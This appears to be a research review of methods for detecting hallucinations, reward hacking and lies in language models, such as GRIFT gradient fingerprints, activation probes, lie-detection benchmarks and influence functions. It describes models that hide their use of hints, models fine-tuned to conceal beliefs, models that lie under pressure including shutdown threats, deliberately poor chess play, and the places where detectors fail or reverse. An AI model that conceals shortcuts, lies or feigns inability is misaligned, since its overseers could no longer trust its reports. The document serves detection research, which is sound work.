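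Some of the numbers depend on very few answers. On HalluScore, Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 score of 97.77% in every run. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers that are flagged.) A detector that flags everything gets exactly this score if 197 of the 206 test answers are false. The AUROC for that model therefore seems to depend on about nine correct answers, and its rise from 0.57 to 0.72 after transfer may be chance. For the tests between languages, Alansari and colleagues also used the test set itself to rescale its features, which a detector given one answer at a time could not do.

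Mrykhin and Malykh found even weaker transfer between unlike tasks. With Gemma 3 12B, they trained detectors on two of three datasets (trivia, school maths and medical exam questions) and tested them on the third. AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.63. AURORA's transfer results look much better, but its four datasets are more alike, and it is unclear how well it would judge answers that the tested model wrote.

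### Controls for gradient classifiers

The simplest control for question difficulty is to give a second classifier only the question and measure how much better the detector does than that classifier. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that clues in the question partly inflate the detection results in several earlier studies.

Withholding the answer can have little effect. Mrykhin and Malykh improved a standard activation probe by adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input. The improved probe, applied before the model had written anything, beat a standard probe applied after the answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Hidden states at that point may already reflect the answer the model is about to give, so a full set of controls would also include a classifier that reads the question without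 using the tested model. If this classifier does equally well, the detector has learned about trivia questions in general.

A stricter test compares several answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did in their measure of knowledge. Grad Detect would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this test, because its score depends only on the question. The test could also be applied to AURORA, because each answer has its own gradient.

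The tested model should write both the true and the false answers, so that the comparison is about its own errors. HARP's training procedure comes close to this by generating ten answers to each question with the tested model and labeling all of them, so some questions supply both true and false examples. Sampling both groups in the same way also removes differences in who wrote the answers. Some differences in length and phrasing will remain, and a classifier trained on the text of the answers can measure how large they are.

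A detector can also be built on a different model from the one that wrote the answers. Mrykhin and Malykh tested this on trivia answers, and the detector built on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, typically performed best, even on other models' answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector designed to work this way, in which a separate observer model reads the responses. If an observer's gradients identify false answers as well as the gradients of the model that wrote them do, the signal comes from the text and the observer's knowledge, so it can't be evidence of anything the writing model knows but does not say.

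Finally, activation probes need to be tested on the same answers and layers as gradient classifiers, with similar capacity and equal tuning. The probe need not be a large network. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested classifiers on the hidden states of three models with around seven billion parameters, using paired true and false examples. Ordinary logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. Most of the signal was a shift of the average hidden state in a single direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance.

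Gradients contain no facts from outside the model, so any advantage over activations has to come from making existing information easier for a classifier to extract. Testing this would mean training one classifier on activations, one on gradients and one on both, and giving all three the probability of the answer. Neither Grad Detect nor AURORA has been tested this way. In the closest comparison, HARP, which uses activations, did slightly better than AURORA, which uses gradients, on familiar data but worse on average after transfer.

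## Tests on hidden shortcuts and deliberate lies

A detector can tell true answers from false ones without measuring honesty. Testing for honesty requires cases where a model's text misrepresents what the model did or believes. Among gradient studies, *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It uses GRIFT (short for Gradient Fingerprint) to find models that take an answer from a hint and then write reasoning that never mentions the hint.

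### How GRIFT works

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding any final answer that passes an automatic check, regardless of the reasoning before it. A model can earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of Wang and colleagues' maths examples, a disguised hint in the prompt contains the correct answer, 6. The model writes a plausible solution that ends in 6 and doesn't mention the hint. Without the hint, it answers 5.

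GRIFT turns each response into a short vector, its fingerprint, in four steps.

1. It selects the five layers where the hidden states change most from one layer to the next.
2. It attaches LoRA adapters to the attention matrices in those layers and computes the adapters' gradient for the model's whole response, given the prompt. This is an own-output gradient whose target includes the reasoning as well as the answer.
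3. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which shrinks it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.
4. It rescales the result to a length of 1.

The last step discards the gradient's length, which removes the most direct influence of the model's confidence. But confidence still affects the gradient's direction, because tokens to which the model gives a probability near 1 add almost nothing to the sum. If a model is nearly certain of 280 tokens in a 300-token solution, the other 20 largely determine the fingerprint.

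K-means, a standard clustering method, then divides the fingerprints into two groups. It doesn't identify which group contains the hacks, so a strong language model reads the 16 responses nearest each group's centre and marks each as a hack, genuine or unclear. The procedure needs only these 32 judgements. The model sees the prompts and the reasoning, but nobody tells it what the loophole is. The group with more genuine-looking responses becomes the "genuine" cluster, and GRIFT scores every response by its distances to the two centres.

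### Ground truth from swapped hints

For maths and code, Wang and colleagues label responses with a swapped-hint test. They run the model once with a hint that gives the correct answer and once with one that gives a wrong answer. They count its solution as genuine if the model is right both times, and as a hack if it is right only with the correct hint.

This is better evidence than a reader's opinion of the reasoning because it directly tests whether the answer depends on the hint. But it will mislabel some responses. If a model ignores hints and solves a problem half the time, the second run would fail by chance after half of its correct solutions, and the test would label those solutions as hacks. Repeating each run several times would reduce this error. A wrong hint may also mislead a model that could have solved the problem without one.

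The third task uses logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and contains no hint. Each question has only a few options, so the loophole is that a model can earn rewards by guessing. GPT-5 read the responses and labelled them as hacks if the reasoning was unsound. These labels have little to do with concealment. A model that reasons badly and picks the right option by luck isn't hiding anything, and GPT-5 could find the flaws only because they were visible in the text.

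### Detection results

Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two earlier methods on small Qwen models at several points during training. CoT-Monitor uses another language model to judge whether a response looks like a hack. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at various points and makes the model answer immediately, on the theory that a model with a shortcut can answer correctly after little reasoning. The table gives approximate F1 scores.

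| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | CoT-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Code | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Maths, early in training | 0.67–0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

GRIFT leads by a wide margin, but F1 is an awkward measure here because it depends on how common hacks are and on whether hacks or genuine solutions are the positive class. The paper doesn't specify which class it used. On the code task, 81% of responses were hacks by step 300 of training, so a detector that flagged every response at that point would have an F1 of 0.90 for hacks.

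The maths F1 scores seem to measure how well GRIFT identified genuine solutions, not hacks. At step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks, GRIFT's F1 was 0.16. Splitting the responses in half at random would give about 0.14 for genuine solutions and 0.65 for hacks. If the scores are for genuine solutions, the early results are less impressive than they look. In a separate comparison of text features at step 5, Wang and colleagues count 261 genuine solutions among 370 maths responses. Calling all 370 genuine would give an F1 of 0.83, while GRIFT's was 0.77 at that step. The F1 scores may come from a different mix of responses, so this doesn't show that GRIFT was useless, but AUROC would have avoided the problem.

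Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse at step 20 to K-means, which tends to produce groups of similar size even when one kind of response is rare. On the logic problems, a third cluster appeared by step 25, and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.77. They argue that detection matters less once hacks dominate, because the best time to intervene is earlier. That makes sense for a developer watching a training run, but someone auditing a finished model doesn't know how often it cheats. If it cheats almost always or almost never, the two clusters will probably reflect some other difference between responses.

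An appendix compares GRIFT with detectors that don't use gradients, all on the maths task.

| Training step | GRIFT | Clusters of hidden states | Clusters of text embeddings | Trained classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Before the collapse, gradient clusters beat clusters of hidden states from the same layers by 6 to 12 points. This is some evidence that gradients make it easier to separate hacks from genuine solutions without labels.

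The trained classifier's results are hard to believe, though. It had labels and used hidden states from the same layers, yet at the first three steps it did much worse than clustering without labels. A properly fitted classifier should at least match the clusters, so the experiment doesn't show how GRIFT compares with a good activation probe.

### Using the fingerprints in training

GRIFT also helped filter training data. Wang and colleagues stopped training before hacks became dominant, sampled new responses, kept those with correct answers, and used GRIFT to choose which of these to train on. In maths, 88% of the responses selected with GRIFT passed the swapped-hint test, compared with 71% of those selected with TRACE.

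The resulting maths model solved 37.1% of the test problems without relying on the hint. Filtering with TRACE gave 35.0%, and choosing at random gave 32.0%. Ordinary training with the hints left in gave 5.7%, and training on clean prompts gave 48.4%. On code, GRIFT raised true accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while the other two filters lowered it.

A filter like this can be worth using even if nobody knows what it detects.

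### What separates the clusters

Problem difficulty could explain much of GRIFT's results. A response counts as genuine if the model can solve the problem despite a misleading hint, so genuine solutions will mostly be to easy problems and hacks to hard ones. A fingerprint that reflected difficulty would do well on this test, as it could for Grad Detect. The presence of a hint can't explain the results, because the maths and code prompts all contained one.

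Wang and colleagues limited the range of difficulty by keeping only problems that a larger model solved at least once in four tries. Those problems still vary a lot in difficulty for a model with three billion parameters. Comparing hacks with genuine solutions to the same problem would be a better control.

The style of the reasoning could also explain the result. Hacks and genuine solutions had similar numbers of characters, words and sentences, so length can't be the main explanation. Clustering the text embeddings worked less well than GRIFT, so broad differences in wording or topic probably don't explain everything.

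But a strong reader could tell typical members of the two clusters apart by reading them. In the labelling step for the code task, the judge marked 94% to 100% of the responses near one centre as genuine, but at most 16% of those near the other. The judge saw only the most typical responses in each cluster, which exaggerates the contrast. The swapped-hint test separated the clusters less sharply, with 55% to 59% of the "genuine" cluster passing and about 9% of the other. More than 40% of the responses in the "genuine" cluster therefore depended on the hint, even though the typical ones looked genuine to the judge.

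The naming step also needs some visible difference between the clusters. If every hack looked exactly like a genuine solution, the judge could not tell which cluster was which. CoT-Monitor used a 32-billion-parameter model on the code task, so its F1 of 0.10 may reflect that model's limits more than what can be detected from the text. Wang and colleagues explain that having GPT-5 read every response would have cost too much.

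Even a perfect score would show only that GRIFT detects reliance on a hint, not that it detects concealment. To test for concealment, researchers would need a third group of responses in which the model uses the hint and admits it. If the fingerprints of these responses fell in the same cluster as those of the hidden hacks, GRIFT would be detecting shortcuts whether or not the model hides them.

A hidden shortcut may not involve a lie, since the answer is correct and each step of the written solution may be true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows experimentally that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. Results on hidden shortcuts and lies therefore have to be judged separately.

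### Labelling lies by what the model believes

According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), many earlier honesty benchmarks confuse a model's lack of knowledge with deception. A belief-relative label avoids this by comparing each statement with what the same model says when it has no reason to lie.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, describe how they produced such labels at Anthropic. They first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. Then they asked again under pressure, such as a role as a public relations manager or a threat to shut the model down. They treated conflicting answers as a candidate lie, and in many settings they asked a follow-up question to see whether the model would stand by its second answer. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers.

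The review changed about 25% of the labels. Much of the mislabeling involved sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and the original labels counted a random change as sycophancy whenever it matched the user's opinion. The swapped-hint test can produce the same kind of error. GPT-5's labels aren't fully reliable either. On samples of about ten responses per category, its labels matched a human annotator's for all of the sycophancy cases, 80% of the factual lies and 70% of the unfaithful reasoning cases.

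One of the twelve settings closely resembles GRIFT's. After examples taught the model that starred answers are correct, the researchers put a star next to a wrong answer. The model picked it and justified the choice without mentioning the star. For instance, it chose "a graph" as the best way to record data about fish populations and explained that graphs are good for comparing quantities.

This is labeled a lie, but Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may have no access to the cause of its choice. It would then be inventing a plausible reason, as people sometimes do, rather than hiding the real one. The same could be true of the models in the GRIFT experiments.

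*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection that many recent studies use, takes a similar approach to belief. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models generated across seven datasets, according to *Red Team* (2026), a call for new datasets from Cadenza Labs, the group behind the collection. A response counts as a lie if the model states something it believes to be false. A model is taken to believe an answer if it gives that answer consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie. What the model has just seen can also be evidence of belief, so a model lies if it sees its code fail the tests and then writes "I fixed the code, it runs now". The collection sorts lies by whether they concern the world or the model itself, and by whether the prompt encouraged them or training instilled them.

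This definition does not require intent to mislead. EleutherAI (2026), a research group that has competed in lie detection, gives an example in which a model explained that Ankara is in Turkey, said it would give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then wrote that Ankara is in Luxembourg. *Liars' Bench* counts this as a lie, although the response would not mislead anyone.

### Lies the detector has not seen before

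Even with good labels, a detector may not learn to recognise lying. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. On the types of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

The detector generalised better between behaviours that were similar on the surface. Training it on one kind of feigned inability helped it recognise another, in which models deliberately played chess badly, but training it on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

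Hopkins and colleagues note that models may be unable to access the causes of their own answers. They also cite two concerns from Smith and colleagues, that some labelled lies may be reflexes and that a role-play prompt may change what the model believes. In each case, a detector can do extremely well on familiar data by learning the features of each setting. A gradient classifier could do the same, so it would need to be tested on types of lie that were not in its training data.

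Lies that come from training are especially hard to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 reasoning models to hide something, such as the user's gender or the model's own ability at maths, and checked that the hidden belief appeared in the models' written reasoning. Three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies induced by a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies. A judge that read the reasoning still reached 0.82, but the comparison favours such a judge because the researchers had selected the models by their reasoning.

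### Comparing a liar with a model that is sincerely wrong

Lies are usually false, so a detector that responds to falsehood will appear to detect lies. To rule this out, researchers can compare a lying model with one that gives the same false answer sincerely. Nyoma (2026) built this control for activations in *Rift*.

Nyoma fine-tuned one GPT-2 model to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. He fine-tuned a second model, the "naive liar", only on wrong answers, so that it would have no correct answer to suppress. Any internal difference between the two models when both answer wrongly can't be explained by the answer being false.

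The measure is called residual rank. The hidden states for a text form a matrix with one row per token, whose singular values σ₁, σ₂, … record how much of its content lies along each of its main directions. Residual rank is the share outside the top eight:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Nyoma proposes that a model holding back the truth has more competing content in its hidden states. The table gives the averages for 20 questions that were not in the training data.

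| Model | Correct answer, no trigger | Lie, with trigger | Naive liar's wrong answer, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

Residual rank was more than twice as high for lies as for the naive liar's errors. Nyoma takes this to mean that the measure tracks conflict with the model's knowledge rather than error alone.

I don't think the experiment supports this, because the lies were the only answers with a trigger in the prompt. The trigger adds tokens, and residual rank rises with the number of tokens. If all the singular values were equal, a ten-token prompt would have a residual rank of 0.20 and a twelve-token prompt 0.33. The two conditions without a trigger have almost identical scores, even though one produced correct answers and the other wrong ones, as we would expect if the trigger explained the whole difference.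 Giving the naive liar the same trigger would separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of lying.

Nyoma did control for length in a different experiment, where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave false answers as part of a role-play. He added copies of the word "Note:" to the honest prompts until they were as long as the role-play prompts. The average for honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, well below the 0.238 for lies. But repeating a word adds little variety to the hidden states, so this is a weak control for a detailed role-play instruction. The experiment also had no naive liar.

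It is also unclear what the naive liar believed. GPT-2 may have learned some of the facts before fine-tuning, and training on a few wrong answers wouldn't necessarily erase them.

The design is still worth copying for gradients, but it would be easier to collect both kinds of false answer from one model, using its neutral answers to tell lies from sincere errors. Residual rank is a single number, so it can be compared across models, but gradients from models with different weights can't be compared entry by entry. A detector that separates the lie from the sincere error in many pairs with similar prompts and answer probabilities would be responding to something other than falsehood or confidence.

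Another option is to compute the gradient of the pressured answer as if the model had given it in response to the neutral question. A lie would have a low probability in that context, and so a large gradient, while a sincere error would have a small one. This would probably work, but only because it repeats the belief test. The answer's probability, which takes one forward pass to compute, would distinguish the two equally well.

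### Probes that reversed in Aletheia's Quest

A contest in summer 2026 tested lie detectors more broadly. Its official page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), says that nine independent teams would supply the datasets and that the ranking would use average AUROC on data the competitors hadn't seen. Competitors in the black-box track could read the conversation and question the suspect model, and those in the white-box track could also use its internals.

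EleutherAI led for most of the month and finished the public phase with AUROCs of 0.945 on the white-box track and 0.926 on the black-box track. Another team overtook it on the last day with about 0.97 and 0.95. Access to the model's internals therefore added very little. Even EleutherAI's white-box entry relied mainly on a separate judge model, which checked the suspect model's claims, and on the suspect model's own assessment of its transcript. It used an activation probe only when the transcript involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

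The team had trained more than ten probes, which often did well on the development data but dropped to chance on new data. After the contest, it tested five of them on a collection of 28 datasets. All five did very well on some datasets, but each was significantly worse than chance on at least one, giving lies lower scores than honest answers. A detector reversed in this way is worse than a useless one because it tends to pass lies as honest. EleutherAI thinks the probes pick up real signals whose meaning changes with the setting. Gradient-based detectors could fail in the same way.

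### Identical replies

Lies and honest answers usually differ in wording, so a detector can score well by picking up on wording rather than dishonesty. For example, the *Liars' Bench* dataset on denied knowledge contains hazardous questions that a model has shown it can answer but may claim not to know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that 125 of Llama 3.3 70B's 139 lies on this dataset were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916. They also tried 1,000 random directions in the model's hidden states, and one in forty scored above 0.926.

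They therefore looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. To detect the lies, they added the same denial after questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, then built a direction from the difference between its hidden states in the two cases. This direction reached an AUROC of 0.793, while 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. The same method worked on Mistral, barely beat the random directions on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

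Even when the replies are worded identically, the questions still differ, and EleutherAI found that this matters a great deal. It asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each and kept 60 that the model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. It then attached the same reply to all of them, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie for the questions the model got right and honest for the rest, so the lies can't be identified from the reply's wording.

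Three judge models nonetheless identified the lies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew, since language models learn from much of the same text. Whether the judge Qwen 3.5 9B knew the answer predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, without any reply from Gemma. Within the set of questions the judge could answer, and within the set it couldn't, the remaining signal was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

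The activation result, an AUROC of 0.793 on identical denials, is no higher than the AUROC obtained on trivia using another model's knowledge, although the two studies used different questions and models. Al Zami and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate what the model knows from how the questions differ.

### No gradient tests on lies yet

Literature searches turned up no study that has tested a gradient-based detector on lies labeled according to what the model believes. GRIFT targets shortcuts, while Grad Detect and AURORA target incorrect answers. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) uses an activation probe as its detector and gradients only to examine which information the probe uses. It also prompted models to argue for wrong answers without first establishing what each model believed.

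EleutherAI's trivia set would be a good place to start. Every reply in it is the same, so an own-output gradient would be identical to a fixed-reply gradient that uses that reply as its target. A method like Grad Detect's, which ignores the answer, could therefore compete without a disadvantage. The score to beat would be 0.82. The most informative questions would be those the judge can't answer, because its knowledge wouldn't help, and Gemma can answer some of them.

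A second suspect model would make the test stricter. Researchers could choose questions that Gemma can answer and the other model can't, and vice versa, and attach the same denial to all of them. Each denial would then be a lie from one model and honest from the other. A detector that had only learned which questions are generally hard would rank the questions the same way for both models, so it would fail on at least one.

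Computation time could be an obstacle. The contest allowed 30 minutes for each set of 400 transcripts, or 4.5 seconds per transcript. Wang and colleagues report that GRIFT takes 2.8 minutes per response, or about 19 hours for 400. That is surprisingly slow for one forward and one backward pass through a small model, so a more efficient implementation might fit within the limit.

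## Tracing an answer to its training data with influence functions

The detectors described so far use only an answer's gradient. Researchers can also compare that gradient with the gradients of training documents to estimate which documents made the answer more likely. If a model answers "Oasis" because it learned where the band made its debut, the documents with the highest estimated influence should include one that states this fact. If it made up the answer "the Stone Roses", these documents should be about something else, perhaps Manchester bands in general.

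The documents also bring in evidence from outside the model, and anyone can read them to check what the model could have learned.

### Deriving the influence of one document

Influence functions come from statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks to estimate how a prediction would change if the training set lacked one example. The estimate uses derivatives because retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long.

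Suppose training has minimised the average loss J over N documents, and we then give document z a small extra weight ε. The new weights θ(ε) minimise J(θ) + ε L_z(θ), where L_z is the loss on z. We can derive the influence of z in four steps.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L_z(θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L_z = 0, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss.
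3. Solving for the change in the weights gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L_z.
4. Let L_q be the loss on the question with the model's answer as the target. The answer's log-probability is −L_q, so by the chain rule it changes at the rate

I(z, q) = ∇L_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_z

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely. Adding a second copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N. The query gradient, ∇L_q, is the own-output gradient that the earlier detectors use.

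Suppose a model has two weights, the query gradient is (2, 1), and H is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.5. The inverse of H is then diagonal with entries 0.1 and 2.

| Document | Gradient | Dot product with query | Cosine similarity | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 7 | 0.99 | 2 × 0.1 × 3 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.6 |
| B | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.80 | 2 × 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.2 |

Document A is more similar to the query by either measure, but B has more influence. With 1,000 training documents, a second copy of B would raise the answer's log-probability by about 0.0042, which makes the answer roughly 0.4% more likely.

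The ranking changes because the loss curves steeply along the first weight. Many other documents depend on that weight, so A can move it only a little, while B can easily move the second weight, which few documents constrain. Koh and Liang showed this effect in a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7, although many actually made the model less likely to recognise it.

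### Gradient similarity, EK-FAC and TrackStar

The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, which rarely happens with language models. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead of the Hessian.

Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn, a well-known version, sums these products over several training checkpoints. Researchers often use cosine similarity instead, because with dot products a few documents with very large gradients rank highest for every answer. Leaving out the Hessian treats all the weights as equally constrained, the same simplification Grünefeld and colleagues made when they reduced epistemic uncertainty to a gradient norm.

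EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps much of the curvature. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used it at Anthropic on models with up to 52 billion parameters. It treats each layer separately and takes advantage of the fact that a layer's gradient is built from outer products of an input a and a backward derivative g. If a and g vary independently, two much smaller matrices can describe the layer's curvature: A, the average of a ⊗ a, and S, the average of g ⊗ g. Applying the inverse to a gradient matrix V then takes two ordinary multiplications:

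S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the full curvature matrix would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S have 16.8 million each. Because a and g are not independent, EK-FAC keeps the directions given by A and S but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. It also adds a small constant, called damping, to every curvature so that nearly flat directions don't produce enormous scores.

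EK-FAC made the Hessian manageable, but Grosse and colleagues still had to compute a gradient for every candidate document. They searched only a fraction of the training data and used gradients from only the MLP layers, the paired matrices in each block.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, a method designed to search a whole corpus. TrackStar turns each text into a vector in four steps.

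1. It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimiser has already estimated.
2. It multiplies the result by a random matrix to shrink it to 65,536 numbers.
3. It multiplies this by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix that records how the shrunken gradients vary together. R replaces the Hessian.
4. It rescales the vector to a length of 1.

The influence score is the dot product of a document's vector and the query's. Chang and colleagues estimate R partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever all queries share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". Otherwise, that shared wording would bring up documents that merely resemble the question format. Each document's gradient is computed once and reused for every later query. Storing the vectors for 365 million web passages took 87 terabytes.

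### What fact tracing found

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) set up the first quantitative test of tracing methods in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned a language model on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and selected facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model presumably learned these facts from the sentences that express them, so a good tracing method should rank those sentences first.

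The paper compared TracIn with BM25, a standard keyword search that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model. The paper measured both by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages a score for each query: 1 if the top document supports the fact, 1/2 if the first supporting document comes second, and so on. BM25 reached 0.78. TracIn reached 0.62 with gradients from before fine-tuning and 0.49 with gradients from the fine-tuning stage.

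The earlier gradients worked better, which is odd because the model learned these facts during fine-tuning. TracIn also performed best when it used only the gradient of the embedding layer, the layer closest to the words. Both results suggest that TracIn succeeded partly by matching wording, although the embedding layer's gradient also reflects what later layers do.

Akyürek and colleagues thought the real facts put TracIn at a disadvantage because the model may have partly known some of them already, which leaves little gradient to trace. They call this problem saturation. To avoid it, they invented facts about entities with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that the query and the supporting sentence often shared few words. On these facts, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88.

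Keyword search has other weaknesses. *FASTTRACK* (2024) gives an example in which the top result supports a claim about a company's audience, the second contradicts it and the third is unrelated. When the researchers paraphrased the queries, BM25's performance dropped sharply.

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with an eight-billion-parameter model and 5,415 facts. They also measured influence directly by training the finished model for one step on a retrieved document and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives averages over the top ten documents. The first two results columns cover 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and the last two cover the 365 million web passages that the model trained on.

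| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Change in probability, Wikipedia | MRR, web | Change in probability, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.641 | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.601 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.346 | +2.11% |

Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding documents that state the fact, but training on the documents TrackStar found raised the answer's probability more. Even training on Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

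The measure of influence favours gradient methods to some extent, because a gradient predicts the effect of one small training step. The measure also describes the finished model. If the model learned the fact from a document early in training, more training on that document may have little effect, and its gradient will then be small. The result still shows that a high influence score is poor evidence that a document supports the answer, but for these reasons it doesn't show that models learn facts mainly from documents that fail to state them.

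Chang and colleagues found that the gap between the two narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, but it remained wide in the largest model.

The influential documents often mention only part of the fact. For facts of moderate frequency, about 40% of TrackStar's top ten documents stated the fact and another 40% at least partly matched one of its names. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in small models trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten most influential sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% named only one of the two places, 19% named both, and 22% were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23" (the categories overlap). The paper attributes the fragments to cosine similarity, whose rescaling gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

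Long documents cause a different problem. A document's gradient sums over all its tokens, so repeating a loosely relevant phrase can raise the document's score. When the eight-billion-parameter model wrongly gave English as the language of something called *Présent*, one of the top passages repeated the notice "this entry is only available in English" many times.

Grosse and colleagues split a document's influence score by token, which might show which sentence matters. The token scores add up to the document's total, but Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) argue in *Correcting Influence* that neighbouring tokens are correlated, so one token's score includes the effects of others. They instead compute influence on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into parts that are closer to independent.

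### Tracing wrong answers

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 answers from the eight-billion-parameter model that were marked wrong, which is the closest thing to a direct test of whether made-up answers lack support. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten documents supported the model's answer, and many of these answers were right. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the key had Australia, though both countries have one. Most of the other documents matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was often guessing from partial information.

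TrackStar found a supporting document in the top ten for 58.1% of the correct answers to the full set of questions. A detector that classified an answer as correct whenever such a document appeared would have an AUROC of about 0.65 at these rates. This estimate is rough because the 58.1% includes correct answers that the model did not give, and because a more complete answer key would probably improve the result.

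Gradients may not be the best way to build such a detector. In these experiments, a separate language model read each document and judged whether it supported the answer. Keyword search found a supporting document for 88.9% of the correct answers. If it found few for wrong answers, searching the corpus and checking the results would work better than tracing influence. But that would be fact-checking, and would reveal nothing about how the model arrived at its answer.

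### Tracing confidence and misalignment

More recent studies trace a model's behavior, as well as the facts it states, to its training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examines where a model's stated confidence comes from. The model answers a question and then gives the probability that it is right. The study uses keyword search to find ten documents that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the model's reply. It then compares the gradient similarity of each document in one group with that of each document in the other.

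Documents about the question's subject won only about 44% of these comparisons for OLMo2-13B, a model with public training data, compared with about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may imitate expressions of certainty instead of basing its confidence on relevant material. In OLMo2-13B, subject matter counted for more when the answers were correct, but this pattern did not appear in the smaller models.

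One of Xia and colleagues' checks weakens this interpretation. The query gradient covers the question, the answer, the request for a probability and the probability the model stated. When they left out the stated probability, the results hardly changed. They treat this as a sign of robustness, but it also implies that the scores depend very little on how confident the model said it was. Documents about confidence may score well just because the request mentions the probability of being correct.

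Other researchers have used influence scores to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad material, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) scores fine-tuning examples by their influence on misaligned answers, then retrains models on selected examples. Examples with higher scores produced more misalignment, as predicted.

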